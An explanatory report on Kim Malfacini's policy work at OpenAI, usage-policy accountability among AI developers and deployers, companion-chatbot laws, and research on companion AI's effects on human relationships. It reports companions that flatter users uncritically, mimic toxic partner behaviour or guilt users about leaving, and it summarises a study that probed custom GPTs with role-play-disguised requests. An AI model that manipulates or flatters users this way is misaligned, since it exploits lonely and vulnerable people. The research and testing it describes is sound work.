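# Kim Malfacini on AI companions, usage policies and deployer accountability

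## Who is Kim Malfacini, and what have they worked on?

Kim Malfacini is a technology policy specialist who has worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI credited Malfacini as usage policy lead for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. A usage policy is a company's rules for what others may do with its models. In 2025 Malfacini published a paper in *AI & Society* on how companion AI may affect people's relationships with one another. A companion AI is an artificial persona that people design or use to meet social needs, as a friend, romantic partner or confidant.

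Malfacini is not a prominent public figure. Most of the public information about their work comes from a staff profile, the credits for GPT-4 and the 2025 paper, and some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

### Career

The Org's *Kim Malfacini*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, gives the fullest outline of Malfacini's career. The entry is undated and cites no sources, so it is more reliable for the order of the jobs than for their details.

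Malfacini studied global studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 2005 to 2009. The early activities in the profile are largely environmental, including research on biomedical waste, campus organizing for the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition, and a period as a Peace Corps volunteer, directing the construction of 25 latrines for more than 300 people. Malfacini then worked in energy policy at Sunrun, which sells and leases rooftop solar systems, as a public policy analyst, senior manager and director. Malfacini ran legislative and regulatory campaigns there and oversaw the company's work in both areas in the Southeast. Solar installers depend heavily on state rules, such as what a utility must pay a household for its spare power, so the job was largely to persuade the people who write those rules.

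Malfacini worked as a governance manager and a product policy manager at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and writes its own rules for what people may do on them. According to The Org, the work included drawing on academics, think tanks, activists and ordinary users to improve the company's policies, and "overseeing hundreds of NGOs", which presumably means managing Meta's dealings with them.

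Malfacini next worked at OpenAI, and the directory lists product policy coordinator there as the most recent job. It also lists Malfacini as still studying for a master's degree in AI ethics and society at the University of Cambridge, begun in 2022. This suggests that the entry hasn't been updated for some time, so it is weak evidence of what Malfacini does now. OpenAI's own credits are firmer evidence on dates. They show that Malfacini had a leading policy role there by March 2023, and so probably worked there during at least part of the degree.

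### The GPT-4 credits

The credits in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report list Malfacini in three places. The most prominent credit is "Usage policy lead", among fewer than twenty core contributors to deployment. Malfacini is also one of four people listed under "Trust & safety policy", with Rosie Campbell, Andrea Vallone and Dave Willner. The third credit, shared by 42 people, is for "System card & broader impacts analysis". A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and what it has done about them. Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger were the system card co-leads.

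In the same credits, Vallone led "detection & refusals policy", Derek Chen led monitoring and response, and Willner led trust and safety as a whole. OpenAI thus had separate leads for what people may do with GPT-4, which was Malfacini's area, and for which requests the model should refuse. Malfacini is not on the lists for model safety or refusals, or on the three-person list for "overreliance analysis", the heading closest to the subject of the later paper. (In 2023 "overreliance" mainly meant trusting a model's answers too much.) The credits are therefore good evidence that Malfacini was responsible for usage policy, but no evidence that they were working on emotional attachment to chatbots at the time.

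They also don't show who drafted any particular rule, who argued against it or who made the final decision. A policy lead at a large company normally consults and makes recommendations, which executives can overrule. Malfacini's title alone is therefore not enough reason to credit or blame them for a given line of OpenAI's policies.

The job may still have involved more than its name suggests, because usage policies affect how companies build models as well as how customers use them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI reduced the amount of training data that broke its usage policies, "such as inappropriate erotic content", and then trained the model further to refuse certain instructions.

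For part of that later training, people wrote a rubric, a set of rules in something like multiple-choice form. A separate GPT-4 classifier used the rubric to sort the new model's answers to requests into several classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer. These classifications became part of the reward signal, so that the model was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed company policy 29% more often when handling sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. OpenAI also acknowledged that users could still get around the training and that it needed to monitor for abuse after release.

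A company that removes erotic material from the training data and teaches the model to refuse certain requests makes the model less suitable as a romantic partner, whether or not it had companions in mind. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT as a companion, recounts OpenAI's October 2025 announcement that it would begin to support mature content for users who had verified their age. Nothing in the public record connects Malfacini personally with the earlier restrictions or with this change.

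OpenAI's contributor lists for GPT-4o, the 2024 model that could hold a spoken conversation, do not include Malfacini. Of the four people on GPT-4's trust and safety policy list, only Vallone appears. People drop out of such lists when they change teams, leave the company or are busy with other work, so the absence cannot be used to date a departure or a change of role. In the GPT-4o system card, which does not credit Malfacini, OpenAI named "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" among the subjects that needed more research. By 2024 the company was publicly treating emotional attachment as a risk of its general product.

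### The 2025 paper

Malfacini contributed to that research as the sole author of *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships: risks, benefits, and design considerations*, a fourteen-page paper in the October 2025 issue of *AI & Society*. Their only other known research publication is the GPT-4 report, which lists them among hundreds of names.

The paper may have begun as a dissertation for the Cambridge degree, since the subject and dates would fit, but this is a guess. Malfacini's employment matters more to a reader. Some people treat OpenAI's product as a companion, so working on its rules gave Malfacini a view of the problem that few academics have, along with a professional interest in the answer. Neither fact makes the argument right or wrong, and a single-author paper in an academic journal is not a statement of company policy.

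*Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of how the uses of companion apps and assistants overlap, cites the paper, as does *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being. The second study's reference list also includes studies of human–chatbot relationships from 2021 and 2022 and newer benchmarks that test companion conversations for harm. The field has been moving from describing these relationships towards measuring their effects. The citations show that later researchers thought the paper relevant, but they don't show that those researchers confirmed its claims.

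### Companion AI and general-purpose assistants

A persona can count as companion AI either because somebody designed it for company or because somebody uses it that way. Those designed for company are easier to recognize, and the standard example is Replika, a dedicated companion app made by Luka. Luka markets it as an empathetic friend who is always ready to chat, and users create an avatar and then talk to it, often for months. XiaoIce and Chai are other well-known services. According to *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, millions of people subscribe to such platforms, and about half of Replika's users report a romantic relationship with their avatar.

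A handful of ordinary features make these products feel like company. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a study of companion use, lists conversation, memory, emotional responsiveness and availability, which together can give users the sense that the relationship is mutual and continues from one day to the next. People often respond socially to computers even when they know nobody is there. A companion has no feelings, so its care is simulated. It also has no bad moods or competing demands on its time, which can make it easier company than a person, and *Human 2.0?* treats this steadiness as a large part of the appeal.

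A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is built for many tasks, including drafting letters, writing code and answering questions. It also has most of the features of a companion app, since it can converse at any hour, respond warmly and, in recent versions, remember earlier conversations. *AI Companions*, a set of recommendations from the responsible-technology nonprofit All Tech Is Human, notes that people often use ChatGPT and similar chatbots as companions, although they aren't marketed that way. It also cites figures from Common Sense Media, an American organization concerned with children and media: 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion and 52% are regular users. These figures depend heavily on what the survey counts as a companion. The 72% could include both a teenager who once asked a chatbot for advice about a quarrel and one who talks to the same character every night.

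According to *Human 2.0?*, people spend nearly four times as long with AI companions as they do with other chatbots, such as ChatGPT. This figure compares averages across all users. Most people who open ChatGPT want something done and then leave, so they would pull its average down even if a minority confided in it for hours. The comparison is therefore informative about the typical user of each product, but it tells us almost nothing about someone who uses an assistant as a companion.

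For this reason some researchers define their subject by use. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* studies "companion-oriented use" and does not assume that every product in its sample was a dedicated companion. This seems the better choice for research, since it follows the behavior. It is less convenient for anyone writing rules, because a regulator can list companion apps but can find the companion users of a general assistant only by looking into private conversations, or at least inferring something from them. A company may also reasonably object to answering for a use it never advertised, though the objection weakens once it knows that the use is common.

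### Developers, deployers and end users

A developer is the company that trains a model, a deployer makes a model available to users, and an end user is the person who talks to it. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. It also sells access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send text to a model and receive the reply. A company that builds a product this way is a deployer but not a developer.

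Suppose a small firm builds a companion called Sam on another company's model, which it reaches through an API. The model's developer trains it and sets the terms for using it. The firm writes the instructions that give Sam a personality, decides how much Sam remembers, and perhaps has Sam message users who have been away for a few days. The user may not know the developer is involved. If Sam discourages the user from seeing friends, the cause could be the training, the firm's instructions, or months of conversation that neither company has read.

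A contract connects these parties. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and described them as legally binding prohibitions on using a model for specific purposes. Developers do not necessarily enforce these policies. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has called for accountability for both developers and deployers. It wants developers that offer their models through an API to enforce all their existing policies and be more open about how they do so.

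Kim Malfacini has worked first on rules for the companies and people that use an AI model, and then on how AI companions affect a person's other relationships. Both lines of work ask what an AI should be allowed to be to a person, and who is responsible for what it does when one company has trained it, another has given it a name and a character, and someone else has come to depend on it. The stakes can be serious, as the press has reported suicides in which an intense relationship with an AI companion allegedly played a part.

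## Who answers for a deployed model under a usage policy?

Under OpenAI's contracts, the company that offers a model to the public takes on most of the responsibility for what the model does. OpenAI still writes the rules and can cut off anyone who breaks them. A person harmed by the model usually cannot enforce either the contract or the policy, a problem that California and New York began to address in 2025. Malfacini has no known publication or public statement on accountability under usage policies, so this section draws on OpenAI's policy and other people's analysis.

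### The chain of contracts

Suppose Sam, the small firm's companion, runs on an OpenAI model. If the firm signed up for the API in late 2023, it accepted OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) by doing so. These terms incorporate the usage policies, so a firm that breaks the policies also breaks its contract. Under the terms, Sam is a "Customer Application" and the people who talk to it are "End Users". The firm is responsible for what those users do with the model. It also agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's costs if an outsider brings a claim over the application.

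In return, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) indemnify API customers against claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property. If Sam recites a copyrighted novel, OpenAI may have to pay for the firm's defense. If a user's family sues over a suicide, the 2023 terms require the firm to cover OpenAI's costs instead. An indemnity only shifts costs between the two companies, though, and doesn't stop the family from suing OpenAI directly.

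Additional companies can come between the people who write a rule and the person it is meant to protect. Databricks, a data company, keeps a copy of an earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its product documentation, presumably because its customers can use OpenAI's models through its platform and must follow the same rules.

Sam's user has accepted the firm's terms but has no contract with OpenAI over Sam, and people generally can't sue to enforce a contract between two other parties. The user can bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product, but must persuade a court that such law covers a conversation. Someone who uses ChatGPT directly does have a contract with OpenAI. It requires them to follow the usage policies, but that doesn't by itself give them a right to have the policies enforced against others. Under the current policies, a customer whom OpenAI has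 penalized can appeal, and someone harmed by another customer's violation can report it.

### The rules in 2023 and now

OpenAI once approved API products before they launched. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), it stopped making customers wait for approval in October 2022. In November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. In February 2023 it merged its separate rules on use cases and content into one policy. By the time GPT-4 came out in March, with Malfacini credited as usage policy lead, a firm could release a product before hearing from OpenAI, and might never hear from it.

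The February 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* applied to every user of the company's models, tools and services. Among other things, it banned erotic chat and required chatbots to disclose that they were automated. If a product violated the policies, OpenAI might ask the customer to change it, and could suspend or close the customer's account for repeated or serious violations.

The current version took effect on November 20, 2026, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). It has no rule specifically about companions, romantic or otherwise, but several of its general rules could apply to them. Customers may not use the models to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, to promote suicide or self-harm, or to engage minors in sexual or violent roleplay. They also may not state or imply that an AI holds professional credentials, so they could present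 Sam as a boyfriend but not as a licensed therapist.

A lot depends on how OpenAI interprets these phrases, because the policy doesn't define what counts as exploiting a vulnerability. A companion that tells a lonely user how much it will suffer when they log off may be doing that, or it may be playing the character the user asked for.

OpenAI again requires prior review for one kind of business, services that give third parties direct access to its models. Building an OpenAI model into an application doesn't by itself require review, so the maker of Sam could still launch without asking. OpenAI may also exempt particular partners from some of its rules case by case, sometimes under separate written terms, so the published policy is an incomplete guide to what any given deployer has agreed to.

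### The ban on romantic GPTs

For nearly two years, OpenAI probably had a rule aimed specifically at companions. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users make by writing instructions and adding files, without retraining the model, and can share through OpenAI's GPT Store. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI reorganized its policies and added rules for the store, one of which banned GPTs dedicated to "fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities". Bai (2024) recorded the change in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms.

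This rule covered OpenAI's own store but not products built on the API, so a firm could use its own app to offer a romantic persona that OpenAI would have had to reject from the store.

Users broke the rule within two days, according to The Decoder, a technology news site that credited the news outlet Quartz with the finding. The Decoder listed bots called "Korean Girlfriend", "Virtual Sweetheart" and "Your AI Girlfriend, Tsu". An OpenAI spokesperson told Al-Sibai, a reporter at Futurism, that the company had automatic and manual systems for checking GPTs and removed violators "as we see them". Al-Sibai looked through the store and still found many bots that plainly broke the rule.

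A year later, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, could still find such bots by searching the store for "girlfriend". OpenAI reviewed every GPT before publication, using automated and human checks, but the store had more than 159,000 GPTs within two months of release. The researchers built an automated system to test whether checks at that scale were feasible. It collected 782 GPTs in three groups (romantic, cybersecurity and academic) and used GPT-4o to write ten test prompts for each. Some prompts were direct requests for something the policy forbade, and others hid the request in a story or a role. GPT-4o then judged the replies against an expanded version of OpenAI's policy. On a set of replies that people had labeled by hand, its judgments had an F1 score of 0.975, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of real violations a system catches with the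 share of its flags that are correct.

Of the 782 GPTs, 58.7% showed signs of breaking the rules. A GPT failed if even one of its ten replies was bad, and some of the prompts were designed to trick it. The researchers' romance rule was also broader than OpenAI's, since it covered emotionally charged language that might lead to attachment, while OpenAI had banned only GPTs *dedicated* to romance. The percentage measures how often a determined tester could get a forbidden answer, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary users did.

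More important for accountability, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the violations came largely from the underlying model's behavior rather than from anything the GPTs' builders had added. Yet between OpenAI and the builder, OpenAI's current terms make the builder "solely responsible" for output based on the builder's content and settings. A hobbyist who typed a few lines of instructions is therefore answerable to OpenAI for replies whose faults may come mostly from OpenAI's training. OpenAI can also remove any GPT at any time without notice.

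This rule should have been among the easiest to enforce, because it was clear, the bots' names showed that they broke it, and OpenAI owned the model, the store and the review process. None of these reports shows how many romantic GPTs OpenAI removed, and it may have had more urgent things to look for. But a developer that misses a bot called "Virtual Sweetheart" in its own store is unlikely to do better with a companion on someone else's app, where it sees only the text passing through the API.

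The rule probably disappeared on October 29, 2025, when OpenAI replaced its service-specific rules with one set for all products. The company announced mature content for verified adults the same month. In the changelog, OpenAI gives no reason beyond wanting a universal policy, and nothing public links Malfacini to the rule's adoption or removal.

### How much developers check

OpenAI's policy is one of many. Klyman cataloged the uses that 30 developers prohibit in their published policies and counted 127 distinct restrictions. This variety is a problem for a deployer that uses models from several companies, because a product that one developer permits may break another's rules.

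In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that companies publish usage guidelines prohibiting material harm, and gave spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign) as examples. Klyman also notes that seven large developers shared their policies on preventing and monitoring misuse around the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. These early examples mostly concern users who set out to harm someone else. Companion apps don't fit that pattern well, because the person at risk is the customer, who chose to use the app and may be enjoying it.

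Klyman likens these policies to public libraries' rules for 3D printers, which forbid patrons to print items such as ghost guns and swastikas. Libraries and developers can impose similar penalties, such as limiting someone's use or banning them. However, a librarian can see what comes out of the printer, while developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Outsiders can therefore compare the prohibitions but can't tell which have any effect. Strict enforcement can also shut out researchers and prevent beneficial uses, so Klyman doesn't conclude that developers should enforce every rule to the letter.

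In February 2024, the Center for American Progress contrasted the "still minimal" safety measures in developers' own products with the "almost nonexistent" requirements on third parties that use their APIs. It thought this especially worrying because much of the industry's expected growth and profit lay in the API business. It also judged the available safety tools less sophisticated than the systems of big web platforms such as YouTube. According to a follow-up, it recommended better enforcement, more openness, and changes to abuse prevention, data and tooling, and reporting. Most of the current rules are newer than this criticism, but there is still no pre-launch check on an ordinary API product.

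Developers can reasonably reply that the deployer knows far more about how people are using the model. The maker of Sam knows whether it is selling to adults or teenagers, what personality it has written and how long people stay. The developer sees text without most of that background. "I can't stop thinking about you" is harmless in a tool for writing novels but alarming in a message to a fourteen-year-old. Closer monitoring by the developer would also let a company the user has never heard of read more of their intimate conversations. OpenAI's current policy follows this division of labor by offering those who build on its models moderation tools and guidance "so they can support their end users".

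The argument is good but incomplete. The deployer should have the first duty to look after its users because it can notice trouble soonest. But a companion company may earn more the longer people talk, so it can profit from the harm it is best placed to notice. Only the developer can see the same fault recurring across hundreds of products, and only the developer can retrain the model. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right that most violations come from the base model, deployers can't fix them with better instructions alone.

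### What California and New York law add

A contract binds only those who agree to it, and OpenAI can change its policies at any time, but legislation can impose duties that neither OpenAI nor the deployer chose. According to UT Austin, two 2025 laws, California's SB 243 and New York's S3008C, regulate emotionally responsive companion chatbots, other states have followed, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companions. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, thought comprehensive federal regulation unlikely under the current administration.

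California's governor signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The law applies to operators, meaning those who make a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot largely by its ability to give humanlike responses, meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts some products, such as customer service bots and certain video game characters. A general-purpose assistant could well fall within the definition even if its maker never advertised it as a companion.

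As signed, SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

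New York's law took effect in November 2025 and likewise binds whoever operates or provides the companion. Operators must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. They must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation.

The two states differ most over enforcement. In New York, the attorney general brings the case and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California lets a person injured by a violation sue the operator, a right the usage policy does not give them. They can seek an injunction, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

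In Sam's case, both laws most naturally apply to the small firm. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, but it is probably outside both laws if it only supplies the model behind somebody else's companion. Custom GPTs are harder to classify because a user writes the character and OpenAI runs the service, though OpenAI seems the likelier operator. The laws therefore strengthen deployers' duties but don't settle what a developer owes to people who use its model through another company.

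The duties are also limited to disclosure, crises and the protection of minors. An adult who has gradually stopped seeing friends, but who knows that Sam is software and has never mentioned suicide, would probably have no claim under either law.

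## How might companion AI change people's relationships with one another?

Malfacini's 2025 paper describes three ways that companion AI could affect human relationships, each of which could turn out well or badly. People could lose social skills or gain them (deskilling or upskilling). They could replace other people with a companion, or become more eager to seek people out after using one. They could also develop worse moral habits, or better ones.

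Later research partly supports the worry that companions replace human relationships. Heavy users tend to spend less time with other people and to feel slightly worse, but no experiment has shown that companions are the cause. The claims about skills and moral habits are almost entirely untested.

The paper is conceptual, so it gives reasons to expect these effects but does not measure them. It allows for opposite outcomes, so almost any finding would fit one of them. To test the claims, researchers have to specify which users, what kind of companion, and how much use they mean.

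### Deskilling and upskilling

People have to notice when a friend is upset, accept a refusal and apologize after a quarrel, and they usually get better at these things by doing them. A companion AI doesn't require any of this. Someone who spends most evenings with one gets less practice, and may start to expect people to be as undemanding.

*Living with AI Companions* cites Malfacini on this change in expectations and suggests that people who get used to a companion may find the give and take of human relationships tiring or unrewarding.

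Many users value undemanding company. *Digital Companionship* drew on a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. According to the Sentience Institute, users liked the chatbots' constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance". But someone can enjoy a tolerant companion without becoming less tolerant of people, and only that loss of tolerance would be deskilling.

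A client and a human therapist sometimes misunderstand or annoy each other, and the client can learn from putting it right. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, a review of research, warns that a chatbot that validates everything the user says may provide few such occasions. It also suggests that intense use of an AI companion can distort a person's idea of how real relationships work.

Companions can set a bad example too. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) classified harmful behavior by companions in 35,390 conversation excerpts and found that some of it resembled toxic behavior in close human relationships. It suggested that this could weaken users' ability to build and keep relationships. However, it did not track what happened to the users.

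Companions could upskill people by letting them rehearse. A shy person can practice asking for a date, or telling a parent unwelcome news, without fear of ridicule. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review of how dealing with AI carries over to how people deal with one another, reports that people disclose more to a computer than to a person, partly because they are less afraid of being judged. The emotional benefits seem to be similar either way. The review concludes that AI could help people build social skills if they use it as a tool, but could replace relationships if the same benefits are too hard to get from people.

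Putting feelings into words and listening to someone else's feelings at an inconvenient moment are both useful skills in a marriage. Sam gives its user little reason to practice the second, so any gain in skill might be uneven.

The main studies since Malfacini's paper have measured loneliness, well-being or time spent with others, but none has measured these skills directly. Those outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a move to a new city. A better test would randomly assign people to use a companion or go without one for several months. Observers who didn't know each person's group could then rate how well participants handled a disagreement with a partner or friend.

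### Replacement and renewed motivation

An hour with Sam could replace an hour with a friend or an hour of television. *Living with AI Companions* is the most direct attempt to find out which is more common. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, whose characters range from fictional heroes to romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them completed a second survey. The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

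People who scored higher on any of these measures at the second survey also spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were modest when measured in standard deviations, which show how much people typically differ. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. The resulting difference in well-being was only about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person.

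Although the study lasted a year, its evidence of cause is limited because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. The results can't show whether heavy use came before the loss of contact. A user whose friends had moved away might see fewer people and talk to Sam more as a result. Nearly 63% of the original participants also dropped out, many because they had left the platform that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't. The researchers corrected statistically for such differences where they had measured them, but couldn't correct for unmeasured ones.

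They also point out that replacement can damage a relationship even when the user is content. If Sam's user stops calling a sister, the sister loses company and support too. A study of users' well-being would miss her loss because she may never have used a companion herself.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), another long study, provides better evidence on the order of events. It followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a possible cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots for company and then become lonelier. But nobody assigned the participants to use a chatbot, so something else, such as a divorce or worsening depression, could have increased both their chatbot use and their loneliness.

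#### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Experiments can separate cause from correlation if they vary the suspected cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. The trial also randomly assigned them to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The measured outcomes included loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

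In the revised results of October 2025, neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. But the researchers had not randomized the amount of use, so long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have wanted longer conversations. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether using it is better or worse for relationships than not using it.

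*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate experiments. Phang and colleagues also surveyed more than 4,000 users and used automated tools to look for signs of emotional engagement in over 3 million conversations. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. An average across all users could therefore hide a large effect on a few of them. OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, but Malfacini did not.

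#### Making a chatbot warmer

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's personality affects its users. They created five versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, using a steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The versions ranged from a formal one that avoided any relationship to a warm one that joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

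The warmer versions made people more attached. On 100-point scales, participants who had them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those who had colder versions, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation each, and the warmer versions had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later, so repeated contact seems to matter.

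Warmth made no detectable difference to participants' social health, a measure that combined loneliness with social connections. The estimated effect was an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely under these conditions. However, twenty ten-minute conversations take little more than three hours over a month, which is unlikely to have kept anyone from seeing friends. The trial is good evidence that a warm chatbot can make people want more AI company, but weak evidence about the effects of years of heavy use.

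In the first session, participants also rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. This might suggest that most people would get bored before a companion replaced anybody. However, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. This pattern was more common among those who had the warmer versions. If it also occurs over longer periods, people could keep returning to a companion they no longer enjoy much.

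#### Users' own accounts

Few users say outright that they have replaced human relationships with AI. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. About 17 posts (1.1%) explicitly reported replacing human relationships, while 4.3% described avoiding them. One or two posts (0.1%) described using an AI to practice for human relationships.

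About 9% of the posts discussed how an AI partner had affected the writer's relationships with people. Of these, roughly 44% reported neutral or mixed effects, 34% improvement and 22% damage. Some of the damage came from other people's disapproval rather than from lost time or skill. One user wrote that when they told the people closest to them about an AI partner, those people "looked at me like I had lost my mind".

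These figures are a poor guide to how common replacement is. They count posts rather than people, and most of the writers weren't trying to explain what had happened to their friendships. The forum welcomes happy stories, so people who regretted their AI relationships may have left or never joined. A language model sorted the posts into categories, and when the researchers repeated the task with a second model, the results matched only moderately.

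Companion AI may also replace human relationships too gradually for people to call it replacement. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, describes a woman who became less interested in talking to her boyfriend because of her AI companion. She hadn't left him, so she would probably have answered no on a survey about whether she had replaced him. Another participant cared less about finding romance with a human.

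There is less evidence for the opposite possibility, that companions renew people's motivation to seek each other out. One member of the Reddit forum credited an AI with easing their anxiety and wrote that "my relationships with the humans in my life have greatly improved". This is plausible, since a less anxious person may find it easier to call a friend. But Kirk and colleagues found no average gain in social health from a warmer chatbot, and none of these studies directly measured whether a companion made people want more human company.

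### Moral habits

Moral habits include patience, honesty and consideration for others. Sam's user can insult, interrupt or delete it without consequences, and might become ruder to people as a result. A user who is always kind to Sam might become kinder to people. Both predictions depend on carry-over, meaning that how people treat an AI affects how they treat each other.

The way people treat an AI companion may not carry over to how they treat one another. People who are ruthless in a video game are often pleasant in person, because they know the difference between the two situations. But a companion may be harder to keep separate from human relationships, because it is meant to feel like one.

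*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* links carry-over to the belief that an AI has a mind. It cites a study of families with a Google Home speaker in which children aged five to seven believed the device had thoughts and feelings and became attached to it. Adults' beliefs can shift too. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, the warmer versions made AI seem more conscious to participants, by about 11 points out of 100, and moved them about 14 points away from seeing the chatbot as a tool and toward seeing it as a friend. Most participants still didn't think AI was really conscious.

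The first step in the argument therefore has experimental support, because a warm manner can make a chatbot seem more like a person. The second step, that this changes how users treat people, lacks such support because Kirk and colleagues didn't measure it. Any effect could also be good or bad. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw chatbots as humanlike often had better social health but also risked dehumanizing other people.

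Malfacini's claims about good and bad moral habits are still hypotheses, and researchers were still calling for work on the wider question in August 2026. Kent and Medway Mental Health NHS Trust's *AI as companion and adviser* (2026) describes a letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence* arguing that the effects of talking to an AI may extend beyond the conversations.

### Who is most exposed?

Lonely people probably have the most to gain and to lose from an AI companion. If they would otherwise spend the evening alone, talking to a companion displaces nobody, and some company may be better than none. But loneliness also pushes many people to join a club or call an old friend, and a companion that makes it bearable could weaken that push. The same person could experience both effects, with the relief coming first.

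Companions may similarly draw people with mental health problems away from professional help. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites earlier findings that some people replace their therapist with a companion or lose the motivation to look for a therapist. One of its own participants found it hard to tell whether the AI was giving the right answer or just the answer they wanted to hear. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider research, finds better evidence for the benefits of chatbots designed for therapy than for the long-term effects of general companionship, so evidence that a therapy chatbot works gives little reason to expect the same from Sam.

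Teenagers may be more vulnerable than either group because they are still learning how to conduct friendships and romances. They may never have acquired the skills that an adult might neglect and later recover. But all the surveys and experiments described here that followed users over time studied adults.

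## What design did Malfacini recommend, and what has OpenAI done?

Malfacini recommended designing companions to support users' relationships with other people rather than compete with them. OpenAI has partly done this by adding reminders to take breaks from ChatGPT and training the model to encourage human contact, but it offers no gradual way to end an attachment. No known source shows that Malfacini had any part in these decisions.

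### Malfacini's advice

According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), Malfacini argues that a companion's effect on people's lives will depend largely on whether it adds to human company or replaces it. Malfacini reportedly suggests features including prompts to contact other people, reinforcement of considerate behavior, a display of time spent, and a way to wind the relationship down.

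The prompts and the time display are both relevant to whether a companion replaces human relationships. If Sam's user mentions a sister, Sam could suggest calling her. That takes almost no effort, but someone who has drifted away from everyone may have nobody to mention. The time display could show the user that they spent 19 hours with Sam last week.

Reinforcing considerate behavior is meant to shape users' moral habits. Sam might respond warmly to an apology, or decline to continue after a string of insults. Knox and colleagues similarly suggest short timeouts after hostile exchanges. Either measure would improve human relationships only if manners carry over from chatbots to people, which nobody has shown. The wind-down feature is for users who want to leave but find it hard.

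These features do little about deskilling. To give its user practice at handling disagreement, Sam would have to disagree, and perhaps take offense. But the more Sam behaves like a person, the easier it is to prefer Sam to people, so this realism may also encourage users to replace people with Sam.

The features could also reduce a firm's revenue, because users who go back to their friends will spend less time with the companion and perhaps cancel their subscriptions. If only one firm adopts the features, it may lose customers to a competitor whose companion is designed to keep them talking. That is a reason for common rules, and Knox and colleagues suggest that regulators might restrict some practices that maximize engagement.

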